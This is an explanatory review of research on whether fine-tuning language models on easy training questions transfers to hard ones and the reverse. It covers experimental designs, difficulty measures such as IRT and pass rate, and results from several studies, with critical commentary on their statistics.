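# Transfer between easy and hard training data in language model fine-tuning

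## What transfer between difficulty levels means and how it is tested

Fine-tuning takes a language model, a program that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples to adapt it to a narrower job. The examples are usually questions with correct answers, which somebody has to supply. This is easy for grade-school science but slow and error-prone for specialised physics. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people who have doctorates or are studying for them get as many as 40% of sufficiently specific problems wrong.

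If experts can label only the easy questions reliably, it matters whether a model trained on those questions also improves on the hard ones. This is part of a wider problem that AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to train a system on work that its supervisors cannot reliably check. If skill carries over from easy questions to hard ones, the problem is milder than it looks, because supervisors can label only the questions they understand.

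Training on hard questions may also improve a model on easy ones. If it does, a team that can afford only a few thousand labels should probably use them on hard questions. If it does not, a model could do well on a very hard exam even though it has got worse at simple things. For this reason, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) warn against judging models by hard exams alone in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*.

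Easy-to-hard transfer is improvement on hard questions after training only on easier ones, and hard-to-easy transfer is the reverse. The natural baseline for both is matched-difficulty training, which uses different questions from the same difficulty level as the test set.

### Ways of training

In this literature, "training" refers to several different procedures. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer gives the model a question with a good answer and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that answer more likely. Kordi and colleagues used SFT to adjust every weight over five passes through the data.

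QLoRA is a way to fine-tune a model using less memory. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) compressed a model's weights to about four bits each, froze them, and trained only small added matrices called adapters. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48. A linear probe needs even fewer resources. It leaves the model unchanged and trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, which scores each answer option and picks the highest.

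In-context examples don't change the model's weights. The experimenter puts a few solved questions into the prompt before the test question. Hase and colleagues used eight or ten. They count this as fine-tuning, which is a slightly loose use of the term but lets them compare all these methods on the same questions.

Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies no answer to copy. The model makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The variant that matters most here is GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of attempts at one question and scores each against the others:

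advantage = (score of this attempt − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then reinforces the attempts that score above the average and discourages those below it. When every attempt at a question succeeds, or every attempt fails, they all score the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Difficulty therefore affects GRPO in a way it does not affect imitation, where the training data includes an answer even to questions the model cannot solve.

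### The standard experiment

The cleanest way to measure transfer is to vary the difficulty of the training questions and hold everything else fixed. The procedure of Kordi and colleagues is typical:

1. Rank the questions of a benchmark (a standard test set) from easiest to hardest.
2. Cut the ranking into groups of similar difficulty, known as difficulty tiers or bins. Kordi and colleagues used ten equal ones. Their largest benchmark had 12,032 questions, so about 1,200 to a bin; one of the smaller ones had 1,170, so 117.
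3. Train one fresh copy of the model per tier, on that tier and nothing else.
4. Test every copy on every tier.
5. Enter the results in a transfer matrix, a table with one row per training tier and one column per test tier.

The training sets need to be the same size. A copy trained on a thousand easy questions might well beat one trained on a hundred hard ones, and the reason could be unrelated to difficulty.

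When both axes run from easiest to hardest, the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the matched-difficulty results, where training and test questions are equally hard. Cells to the right of the diagonal are easy-to-hard, since their test questions are harder than their training questions, and cells to the left are hard-to-easy. The difficulty gap between training and test grows with distance from the diagonal.

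In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between two difficulty levels in WebShop, a simulated shopping site where a model carries out instructions. They sorted the tasks into an easy and a hard group by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score over eight tries. They then trained the same model with GRPO on one group at a time and tested it on separate tasks from both groups. Scores are out of 100.

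| Training tasks | Score on easy test tasks | Score on hard test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 17.4 |
| Easy only | 88.1 (matched) | 77.5 (easy-to-hard) |
| Hard only | 87.9 (hard-to-easy) | 81.4 (matched) |

Transfer is symmetric when each cell equals its mirror image across the diagonal, so that training on tier 2 helps on tier 9 exactly as much as training on tier 9 helps on tier 2. It is asymmetric when one direction works better than the other. In the WebShop matrix, the model scored 77.5 on hard tasks after training on easy ones, and 87.9 on easy tasks after training on hard ones. These raw scores don't show which direction transfers better, because easy tasks get higher scores even without training. The untrained model scored 44.1 on the easy tasks and only 17.4 on the hard ones.

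Kordi and colleagues built their bins from the benchmarks' public test sets, because thousands of models' answers to those questions are on record. A copy trained on bin 3 has therefore seen the answers to bin 3, so they leave the diagonal of their matrix, where training and test difficulty match, blank. The closest substitute is training on a neighbouring bin. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) kept separate questions for training and testing, so they could fill in the diagonal. They trained one copy on each of seven tiers, plus one on a random mixture of difficulties for comparison.

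### Two ways to score a cell

The usual remedy for the raw-score problem is to subtract where the model started. The zero-shot baseline is the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, with no worked examples in the prompt. For a copy that trained on tier i and takes its test on tier j,

gain over zero-shot = accuracy on tier j after training on tier i − zero-shot accuracy on tier j

in percentage points. A negative gain means that training made the model worse on that tier. On WebShop the subtraction reverses the order of the mirror cells: easy-to-hard transfer is worth 60.1 points and hard-to-easy transfer 43.8. (The easy tasks also had less room left for improvement, so this is still not a perfectly fair fight.)

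Hase and colleagues use a ratio instead, the Supervision Gap Recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training data (the zero-shot baseline). An SGR of 100% means that easy data improved accuracy as much as hard data did, and 0% means that easy data gave no improvement over the baseline. SGR uses only the matrix's column of hard test questions, so it does not measure hard-to-easy transfer.

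### Ranking questions by difficulty

The studies differ most in the first step of the experiment, ranking questions by difficulty. Some rank by properties that matter to people. The simplest is school grade. Hase and colleagues treat science questions from grades 3 to 5 as easy and those from grade 8 as hard, and they also compare high-school questions with college ones. Experts can also rate questions directly, say from 1 to 3. Another method is to count the reasoning steps in a worked solution, so that a maths problem with two or three steps is easy and one with six to eleven is hard. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) includes a similar example from planning, in which researchers train on three-step problems and test on five-step ones.

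Ding and colleagues based human difficulty on performance instead of opinion for part of their collection. For competition mathematics, they used the percentage of contestants who solved each problem. For chess puzzles and programming tasks, they used the records of players and programmers on public websites.

Difficulty can instead be measured by a model's loss on a question, which is high when the model gives little probability to the correct answer. Hase and colleagues computed a measure of this kind with four small models of roughly 7 billion weights each and used it to sort questions for much larger models. The small models stood in for human supervisors who cannot solve the problems they want solved.

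Pass rate, the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that are correct, is a more direct measure of difficulty. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, sampled five answers to each maths problem from the untrained model and classed the tenth of problems with the lowest pass rates as the hardest. Five samples allow only six possible pass rates, so many problems must tie.

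Loss and pass rate measure how difficult a question is for particular models, and the same question may be easy for a stronger model. The SFT experiments in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) support this, since the most useful training difficulty rose as the starting model became stronger.

Item response theory (IRT) spreads the judgment over many test-takers. It is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from nothing but a record of right and wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues treated language models as the students. They collected results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that scores openly available models, and had between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each benchmark. They then fitted the Rasch model, the simplest in common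 use:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and β (beta) is the question's difficulty. P depends only on the difference between θ and β. A model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, because 1/(1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, and a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 2. Its chance on a question of difficulty 1 is 50%, which Stemler and Naples (2021), in *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory*, describe as a perfect match between item and test-taker. A fitting procedure looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole record.

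In the Rasch model, as Stemler and Naples explain, the number of test-takers who answered a question correctly is enough to place it on the difficulty scale. So if every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks questions in the same order as the share of models that answered each one correctly. The Rasch ranking differs from a pass rate mainly in using one answer from each of several thousand models, while a pass rate uses several answers from one model.

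### The benchmarks that recur

A handful of test sets turn up again and again:

- ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge): multiple-choice science questions from US grade schools.
- GSM8K: about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH: competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions across a wide range of academic subjects, at levels that include high school and college.
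- MMLU-Pro: a harder version of MMLU, with questions that call for expert knowledge.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard): the reasoning and comprehension tasks from a larger collection, BIG-Bench, that are particularly difficult for language models.

Each study ranks questions within a benchmark, so "easy" is relative to that benchmark. Kordi and colleagues used only problems from Level 5 of MATH, the dataset's hardest level, so even the easiest tenth of their MATH problems come from that level. The gap in difficulty between the easiest and hardest questions in one benchmark may be smaller than the gap between grade-school science and college physics.

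### Three positions

Researchers who have run these experiments have reached three different conclusions. In 2024, Hase and colleagues concluded from work with Llama-2-70B and other open models of the time that training on easy data prepares a model for hard questions nearly as well as training on hard data. In 2025, Pikus and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 models with GRPO and found that the hardest data worked best. They tested on questions of mixed difficulty, so their claim covers easier questions as well. The third conclusion is that training helps most on questions of similar difficulty and less, or not at all, on questions that are much harder or easier. Ding and colleagues saw this pattern in 2024 when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Kordi and colleagues saw it in 2025 across seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

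## The case that easy training data is nearly enough

In 2024, Hase and colleagues reported that easy questions were nearly as good for training as hard ones, contradicting two earlier studies that had found easy examples to be worse.

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on all of WinoGrande, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that test common sense. They recorded the probability the model gave to the correct answer on each pass through the data. They called a sentence easy to learn if that probability was high on average, hard to learn if it stayed low, and ambiguous if it varied widely from pass to pass. They then trained fresh copies of the model, each on one third of the data.

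| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande validation questions |
|---|---|
| Easiest-to-learn third | 69.4% |
| Random third | 73.3% |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% |
| All of it | 79.7% |

Training on the easiest third of the data did worse than training on a random third, while training on the hardest third came within two points of the full dataset. Easy examples were still of some use. A model trained only on the most ambiguous 17% of the data scored no better than chance, but replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones fixed this.

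Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, found something similar for in-context examples. They put eight solved maths problems into the prompt and varied the number of reasoning steps in the solutions. On GSM8K, their most complex examples averaged 9.0 steps and randomly chosen ones 2.8. GPT-3 scored 55.4% with the complex examples and 49.7% with the random ones. Codex, a related OpenAI model for writing code, scored 66.6% and 60.4%. Using more of the simple examples didn't make up the difference. Twenty-four three-step examples, which have the same total number of steps as eight nine-step examples, gave 51% accuracy on validation questions, against 58.5% for the eight longer ones.

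These headline comparisons used test sets of mixed difficulty, so they don't establish that easy data is worse for hard questions in particular. Fu and colleagues broke down their results by the number of steps in the test question, but their descriptions of the outcome conflict. In the main text, they report that complex examples helped mostly on the simpler test questions and only matched simple examples on the hard ones. In the caption to the same chart, they report that simple examples did better on simple GSM8K questions and complex examples did better on complex ones. If the main text is right, their finding is closer to hard-to-easy transfer than to a failure of easy data on hard questions.

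### The experiments of Hase and colleagues

Hase and colleagues measured performance on hard test questions directly, using four datasets: ARC, GSM8K, the high-school and college questions from five science and computing subjects in MMLU, and StrategyQA. StrategyQA consists of yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

They also tried seven ways of telling easy questions from hard ones. Besides school grade, expert ratings, reasoning steps and the loss of smaller models, they used the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the type of thinking required. For the type of thinking, they used Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from educational research that runs from remembering a fact up to evaluating a claim. For the length measures and the model's loss, the easiest 30% of questions counted as easy and the hardest 30% as hard.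 No dataset had all seven labels. The measures agreed only weakly about which questions were hard, but almost all of them captured something real, since the model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose. (Answer length on MMLU was the exception.)

The main experiments used the base version of Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-70B, which has not been trained to act as a chat assistant. For in-context learning, the prompt held ten solved examples for ARC and MMLU and eight for StrategyQA and GSM8K, where the model also wrote out its reasoning before answering. For linear probes and QLoRA, the training set was only 160 questions because hard questions were scarce. The MMLU subset had just 603 college questions, which had to supply both the hard training set and the hard test set, and the easy training set had to be the same size as the hard one. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random draws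 of training data.

Hase and colleagues illustrated their main measure, SGR, with an example in a talk. The model answered 83.1% of the hard test questions correctly without any training examples, 89.7% with easy examples and 89.9% with hard examples. Easy data therefore recovered 6.6 of the 6.8 points gained from hard data, an SGR of 97%.

The table below shows their results for Llama-2-70B with in-context examples and their estimated 95% confidence margins. The last column is calculated with the same formula, but on all test questions, including easy ones.

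| Dataset | How they measured difficulty | SGR on hard test questions | SGR on all test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% ± 10 | 100% ± 9 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% ± 36 | 96% ± 8 |
| ARC | Type of thinking | 100% ± 20 | 98% ± 8 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97% ± 59 | 100% ± 27 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% ± 93 | 87% ± 32 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% ± 60 | 98% ± 39 |

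These results are the basis for Hase and colleagues' headline claim that easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the gap. Every estimate on hard questions does fall in that range, but some are much more certain than others. For ARC sorted by school grade, the true figure is very likely above 85%. For StrategyQA, the margin of error runs from below zero to well above 100%, so the data are compatible with easy examples being useless or being better than hard ones. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but they tested whether SGR differs from zero, which is whether easy data helps at all. Even on that test, MMLU and StrategyQA each gave a p-value of 0.079 on hard questions, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The best evidence that easy data is *nearly as good* as hard data therefore comes from ARC, where the hard questions are eighth-grade science.

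The pattern mostly held when the training method changed to QLoRA, with SGR between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA. The exception was GSM8K, where easy data did noticeably worse on hard problems. Hase and colleagues point out that easy and hard data did about equally well on the full GSM8K test set. However, easy data did better on the easy and medium problems and hard data did better on the hard ones, which seems to show some advantage to matching the difficulty of training and test.

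In an appendix, Hase and colleagues also tested hard-to-easy transfer by scoring only the easy test questions. Hard training data gave better results on some datasets and easy training data on others, so these experiments don't clearly support the idea that hard data reliably improves a model on easy questions too.

Model size made little difference. On MMLU, SGR was close to 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a post for the Allen Institute for AI, Hase (2024) took this as a sign that easy data would continue to do about as well as hard data as models improved. Hase was extrapolating from three models in one 2023 family. The gap in difficulty between training and test questions mattered more than model size, since SGR fell when the training questions were much easier than high-school ones.

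### When easy data wins outright

The comparisons above use equal numbers of easy and hard examples, all correctly labelled. Hase and colleagues think this favours hard data, which generally costs more to collect and has more labelling errors. They simulated these disadvantages in two experiments, both with linear probes on Llama-2-70B.

The first simulation compared easy and hard training data at equal cost. It used probes trained on 10 to 320 examples and assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, so 40 easy examples were compared with 20 hard ones, for example. Easy data gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. This follows fairly naturally from a high SGR. If the two kinds of data are about equally useful per example, a probe trained on twice as many examples should do better, at least until extra examples stop helping.

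To test the effect of label errors, they assumed that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones and trained on 160 MMLU questions. Easy data was the better choice when at least 10% of its labels were wrong, and therefore at least 20% of the hard data's labels. Below those error rates, they found no advantage for easy data.

The paper's evidence that hard data costs twice as much to collect is quite indirect. The MMLU subset contains 1,143 high-school questions and only 603 college ones, but those counts show how many questions the benchmark's makers gathered, not what each one cost. The evidence that hard data has twice the error rate is better. Expert accuracy is about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the error rate more than doubles. Swayamdipta and colleagues also found that hard examples tend to be badly labelled. They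 trained a simple classifier to flag suspicious WinoGrande labels, and when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the rest.

The case for buying easy data depends on easy and hard examples being about equally useful, and the older studies show that they sometimes are not. RoBERTa learned more from the hardest third of WinoGrande than from the easiest third, despite any labelling errors in the hardest third. In the GSM8K comparison by Fu and colleagues, eight complex examples beat twenty-four simple ones. Where hard examples are much more useful, easy data may not be the better purchase even at half the price.

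### Why ten easy examples might be enough

Hase and colleagues think that when a model can answer college physics questions after seeing ten high-school ones, it is using knowledge it already picked up in its initial training on an enormous body of text. The examples draw out this knowledge rather than teach it, which researchers call elicitation. If fine-tuning works this way, the difficulty of the examples should matter little.

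Some of their numbers fit this picture well. Ten randomly chosen MMLU examples in the prompt raised Llama-2-70B's accuracy on the whole MMLU subset from 48.3% to 56.8%. Training on 160 examples gave less: 53.0% with a linear probe and 52.8% with QLoRA. If the examples were teaching science, one would expect sixteen times as many of them to teach more of it. (The methods differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.)

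To explain the transfer, they suggest that a model may internally represent whether a statement is true, and that training on questions with correct answers gets the model to use this representation when it answers. The representation could work the same way for third-grade biology and college chemistry. They take this hypothesis from other researchers' work on how models represent truth, and their own experiments don't test it directly.

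Elicitation would also explain the conflict with older research. Studies of curriculum learning, which trains models on easy material before hard material, had suggested that the order and difficulty of the data mattered a good deal. Studies of compositional generalisation had found that neural networks struggled to combine familiar steps in new ways. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, because Llama-2-70B had learned far more before fine-tuning than the models in those studies. The same explanation might apply to RoBERTa, which is much smaller than Llama-2-70B.

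A less interesting explanation is that the examples only show the model what an answer should look like, such as a choice of one of four options. To check this, the researchers had ChatGPT write trivial questions in the same formats as MMLU and StrategyQA. One was which item is usually yellow, with cheese, apple, carrot and bread as the options, and another was whether cheese comes from a plant. The researchers put these questions in the prompts of Llama-2-70B and Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x7B in place of real examples.

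Accuracy on hard questions depended on which examples the prompt contained, and in three of the four comparisons the best set of examples beat the others by a statistically significant margin. If only format mattered, every prompt in the right format should have worked equally well, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the models were learning more than the format.

This control is useful, but it also counts somewhat against the idea it was meant to defend, that examples draw out knowledge regardless of their difficulty. If that were entirely true, a question about the colour of cheese should work as well as a question about chemistry. It doesn't, so the difficulty or the content of the examples must matter to some extent. Hase and colleagues say only that the effect is "largely" independent of difficulty, which leaves room for this, but they don't explain where the independence stops. It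 is also odd that, without written-out reasoning, Llama-2-70B got no benefit on hard StrategyQA questions from hard StrategyQA examples.

In the same talk they responded to another objection, that a real test of generalisation would use knowledge the model had never met in training. They said they were trying to elicit things the model may know and its supervisors don't, not teach it anything new. This seems like a reasonable goal for scalable oversight, but it limits the claim. If a model lacks the knowledge a hard question requires, the elicitation account gives no reason to expect easy examples to supply it.

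### Imitating easy solutions in competition maths

Multiple-choice science may suit elicitation unusually well, because a model can often get by on recall. Competition maths requires more than recall. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on MATH, whose problems are labelled by difficulty from 1 to 5. They counted levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. They used Llemma-7B and Llemma-34B, open models with extra training on mathematical text.

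Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each model to imitate worked solutions, either to problems of all levels or only to the easy ones. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in one collection, PRM800K, and ChatGPT wrote those in the other, MetaMath. Sun and colleagues consider the MetaMath solutions to be of higher quality. They tested every model on the same 500 problems, which came from all five levels.

| Model | Solutions | Trained on levels 1–5 | Trained on levels 1–3 |
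|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Llemma-7B | MetaMath | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| Llemma-34B | PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Llemma-34B | MetaMath | 35.4% | 32.2% |

Leaving out every hard solution lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.2 points. These small losses are more impressive because the easy-only models also trained on fewer problems; Sun and colleagues, unlike Hase and colleagues, did not keep the amount of data equal. However, nearly half of the test problems were easy, so the overall scores combine easy-to-easy and easy-to-hard performance.

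For the 7B model, they also reported accuracy on the hard problems alone, and added a version trained only on hard problems (levels 4 and 5). With PRM800K, the model solved 13.0% of the hard test problems after hard-only training, 12.2% after easy-only training and 9.9% after training on everything. With MetaMath, the figures were 15.3%, 14.9% and 13.7%. Easy data therefore worked nearly as well as hard data on hard problems, in line with the 2024 results on science questions. But the accuracies are so low that these gaps amount to a few problems each. Judging from the published percentages, about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so with MetaMath, hard-only training solved 40 of them and easy-only training solved 39.

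Sun and colleagues were less enthusiastic about imitation than Hase and colleagues. Training on all levels gave the best overall score, so they concluded that models have some trouble generalising both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. They also found that training only on easy data lowered scores more when the solutions were better. They guessed that poor solutions teach only the format of an answer, while good ones teach the principles behind it. If that is right, easy and hard data may have performed almost equally partly because neither was teaching much.

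### Using easy problems to train a judge

Their main idea was to use the easy problems instead to train reward models, which take an attempted solution and score how good it is. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so the ability to check might transfer to hard problems better than the ability to solve.

They compared several kinds of reward model. A process reward model scores each step of a solution and learns from step-by-step labels. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the whole solution is right. The version that worked best with PRM800K was trained on both kinds of label. All of them were trained only on problems from levels 1 to 3, but they could still score attempts at a level 5 problem without being given the answer. A simple checker can't do this because it has to compare the attempt with a known solution.

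The simplest way to use such a score is to have the model attempt a problem many times and choose among the attempts. In weighted voting, each attempt votes for its final answer with a weight equal to its score. In one level 5 problem from the study, a robot takes two and a half hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to cross a hallway, and the task is to find the hallway's length, which is 10 metres. The model answered 36 metres in 139 attempts, after mixing up hours and seconds, and 10 metres in 99. A majority vote would have picked 36 metres, but the reward model gave those solutions low scores, so their votes had a total weight of 11.3, against 23.7 for the correct answer.

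A solution's weight in this scheme is the product of its step scores, so one low score can make the weight small. This probably helps on hard problems, where long solutions have more places to go wrong. With 1,024 attempts per problem and a reward model to choose among them, the 34B model reached 52.5% on the 500 test problems. Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting beat majority voting by more on the hard problems than on the easy ones, and concluded that models trained to judge solutions transfer from easy to hard problems better than models trained to produce them.

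They found some support for this outside maths. They trained Code Llama-34B and a reward model of the same size on only the introductory problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 attempts, instead of taking Code Llama's single most likely answer, raised the share of fully correct programs from 6.0% to 10.7% on interview-level problems and from 1% to 3% on competition-level ones. There were only 100 competition-level problems, so the number solved rose from one to three.

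### The reinforcement learning result

A reward model can also supply the score in reinforcement learning, which improves the solution-writing model itself. Sun and colleagues started from the 7B model that had imitated easy MetaMath solutions and trained it further with two RL methods. In PPO, the model makes new attempts throughout training and learns from their scores. In DPO, it learns from pairs of attempts, one better and one worse.

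| Training of Llemma-7B | Easy problems | Hard problems | All 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, levels 1–3 (the starting point) | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Imitation, levels 1–5 | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| PPO on levels 1–3, checking final answers only | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| DPO on levels 1–3, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| PPO on levels 1–5, with the reward model and no answers to hard problems | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
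| PPO on levels 1–5, with correct answers to all problems | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |

The best score, 34.0%, came from models trained with labels for easy problems only. These models beat imitation on all five levels. They also beat the previous best RL result for a model of this kind, 33.0%, which had used labels from every level. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that people could supervise only the easy work and still get a better system. They chose not to use SGR because easy-only training sometimes did better than training on everything, a case that a measure of the "gap recovered" handles awkwardly.

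However, most of the improvement was on easy problems. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 rose from 44.1% at the starting point to 53.8% with the best RL model. On levels 4 and 5 it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is three more problems out of about 262. This is much weaker support for easy-to-hard transfer than the overall score suggests. The table also gives some reason to doubt the value of the hard problems that the reward model made usable, because DPO on easy problems alone got exactly the same scores as PPO with hard problems included.

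The gain on hard problems was somewhat larger when the starting model had learned from PRM800K. For that model, PPO with the reward model raised accuracy from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard problems and from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy ones. Sun and colleagues also ran PPO from the same starting point on one difficulty group at a time, rewarding correct final answers. Training only on easy problems raised accuracy on hard problems to 14.1%, while training only on hard problems lowered it to 9.2%, probably because the 7B model had very few successful attempts at hard problems to learn from.

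Those figures are for a small model from early 2024, and stronger models solve more hard problems to begin with. Later RL results are mixed, but *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found in 2026 that training on only easy problems improved performance on hard ones with most methods, though not with plain SFT.

### Limits that the researchers concede

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a few model sizes and datasets, all within reasoning tasks, and that the robustness of the method needs more work. They also separated easy from hard problems with a single cut between levels 3 and 4, and Hase and colleagues mostly compared an easy group with a hard one. Kordi and colleagues object that such coarse splits can hide what happens at difficulties in between.

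A more basic problem with any experiment of this kind is that the experimenter has to know the answer to a hard question to tell whether a model got it right. Hase and colleagues could therefore only use hard questions that people had already managed to label, which is not the situation that motivates scalable oversight. They say their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before. Llama-2 and Mixtral were trained on huge collections of text, and the questions in ARC, MMLU, StrategyQA and GSM8K had been public for years. If a model has memorised the answer to a hard question, an easy prompt might be enough to bring it out, and the result would look like easy-to-hard transfer. They suspected something like this in Alibaba's Qwen-72B, which appeared to have been trained on StrategyQA questions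 with worked reasoning. They recommend repeating the experiments on private test sets, or on questions written after the models' training data was collected.

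## The case that hard training data carries over to easier questions

Hard questions often contain easier ones. Suppose two houses have three bedrooms each, and every bedroom has two windows. To count the windows, a pupil first has to work out that there are six bedrooms. A model trained on the windows question therefore also practises the bedrooms question, while a model trained only on the bedrooms question never practises the last step. If skills generally build on each other this way, hard questions are a better use of a data budget than the easy ones that Hase and colleagues favour.

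Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built a benchmark called ConsisEval from 732 pairs like the one about houses. They took the easy questions from public test sets: three-step GSM8K problems, short programming tasks, and instructions such as writing a riddle without commas. GPT-4 drafted harder versions, and human annotators chose the best draft and corrected it. Each hard question had to require all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, plus something more. This is stricter than ranking by school grade or pass rate, because a third-grade question and an eighth-grade question may have no steps in common.

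### Solving the hard question and missing the easy one

If skills nested perfectly, a model that could solve the hard question in a pair would always solve the easy one. Yang and colleagues measured how close models come to this with a consistency score:

consistency score = Σ P(easyᵢ) × P(hardᵢ) / Σ P(hardᵢ)

P(easyᵢ) and P(hardᵢ) are the model's pass rates on the two questions in pair i, and the sums run over all pairs. The score is the probability that the model answers an easy question correctly, given that it answered the paired hard question correctly. This is the average of the model's pass rates on the easy questions, weighted by its pass rates on the paired hard questions.

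GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, 92.2% averaged over maths, programming and instruction following. Llama3-70B and Claude 3 Opus were just behind, and Llama2-7B scored 65.5%. So even the most consistent model of early 2024 missed the easy question about 8% of the time after solving the hard one. Some of its mistakes were slips. In one problem, GPT-4's solution correctly called for the time someone spent dancing on Tuesday, but used Thursday's figure in the sum.

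GPT-4 Turbo's average accuracy on the easy questions was 88.6%, so knowing that it had solved the hard partner raises its estimated chance of solving the easy one by only 3.6 points, to 92.2%. Every model had a consistency score above its easy accuracy, and Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that solving hard questions helps with easy ones. It could also just mean that a model that is good at a topic is good at both questions about it.

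Their fine-tuning experiment bears more directly on transfer. They used the number of reasoning steps to pick 2,500 easy and 2,500 hard problems from the GSM8K training set. They then trained Llama3-8B on mixtures of the two, each with 2,500 problems and three random seeds. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems but peaked at 80%. In prompts with one to four examples, hard examples also gave better consistency than easy ones for an instruction-tuned Llama 8B model.

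This is weaker support for hard-to-easy transfer than it sounds, because consistency can change while accuracy on easy questions stays the same. Suppose a model is tested on two pairs of questions, with pass rates of 90% and 50% on the easy questions and 80% and 20% on their hard partners. Its consistency score is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 82%. If training makes the model worse, so that it never solves the second hard question, the score rises to 90%. If training instead raises its pass rate on that question to 80%, the score falls to 70%. Its accuracy on the easy questions is 70% throughout. Yang and colleagues report consistency for their fine-tuned models, not how much each one gained on easy questions, so readers can't distinguish these cases from the reported results.

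### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus and colleagues made a much stronger claim for hard data in 2025, and they did measure accuracy. They ranked training problems by the untrained model's pass rate, then selected the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, the tenth around the median, and a random tenth. They ran GRPO on each selection for 1,000 updates, with one problem and eight attempts per update. The benchmarks were GSM8K and a BBH task in which the model has to keep track of seven objects as people swap them. The table gives the gain over zero-shot in percentage points on the whole test set.

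| Benchmark | Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Shuffled objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

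Training on the hardest tenth of the data gave the best results in all six comparisons. On GSM8K, it raised scores by 34 to 39 points, compared with 3 to 15 for the easiest tenth. A random tenth of GSM8K came within five points of the hardest for every model. This evidence suggests that training only on easy problems is a serious mistake, while selecting the hardest ones brings a modest gain over choosing at random. The shuffled-objects results rest on very little data, because a tenth of that task's 125 training problems is only 12.

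In a separate experiment, Pikus and colleagues split the training problems by whether the untrained model's pass rate was below 25%. Qwen3-4B reached 84% on GSM8K after training on the 409 harder problems, 68% after training on an equal number of easier ones, and 77% after training on both groups together. Adding the easier problems seems to have reduced the benefit of training on the harder ones.

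### Why GRPO needs mixed results

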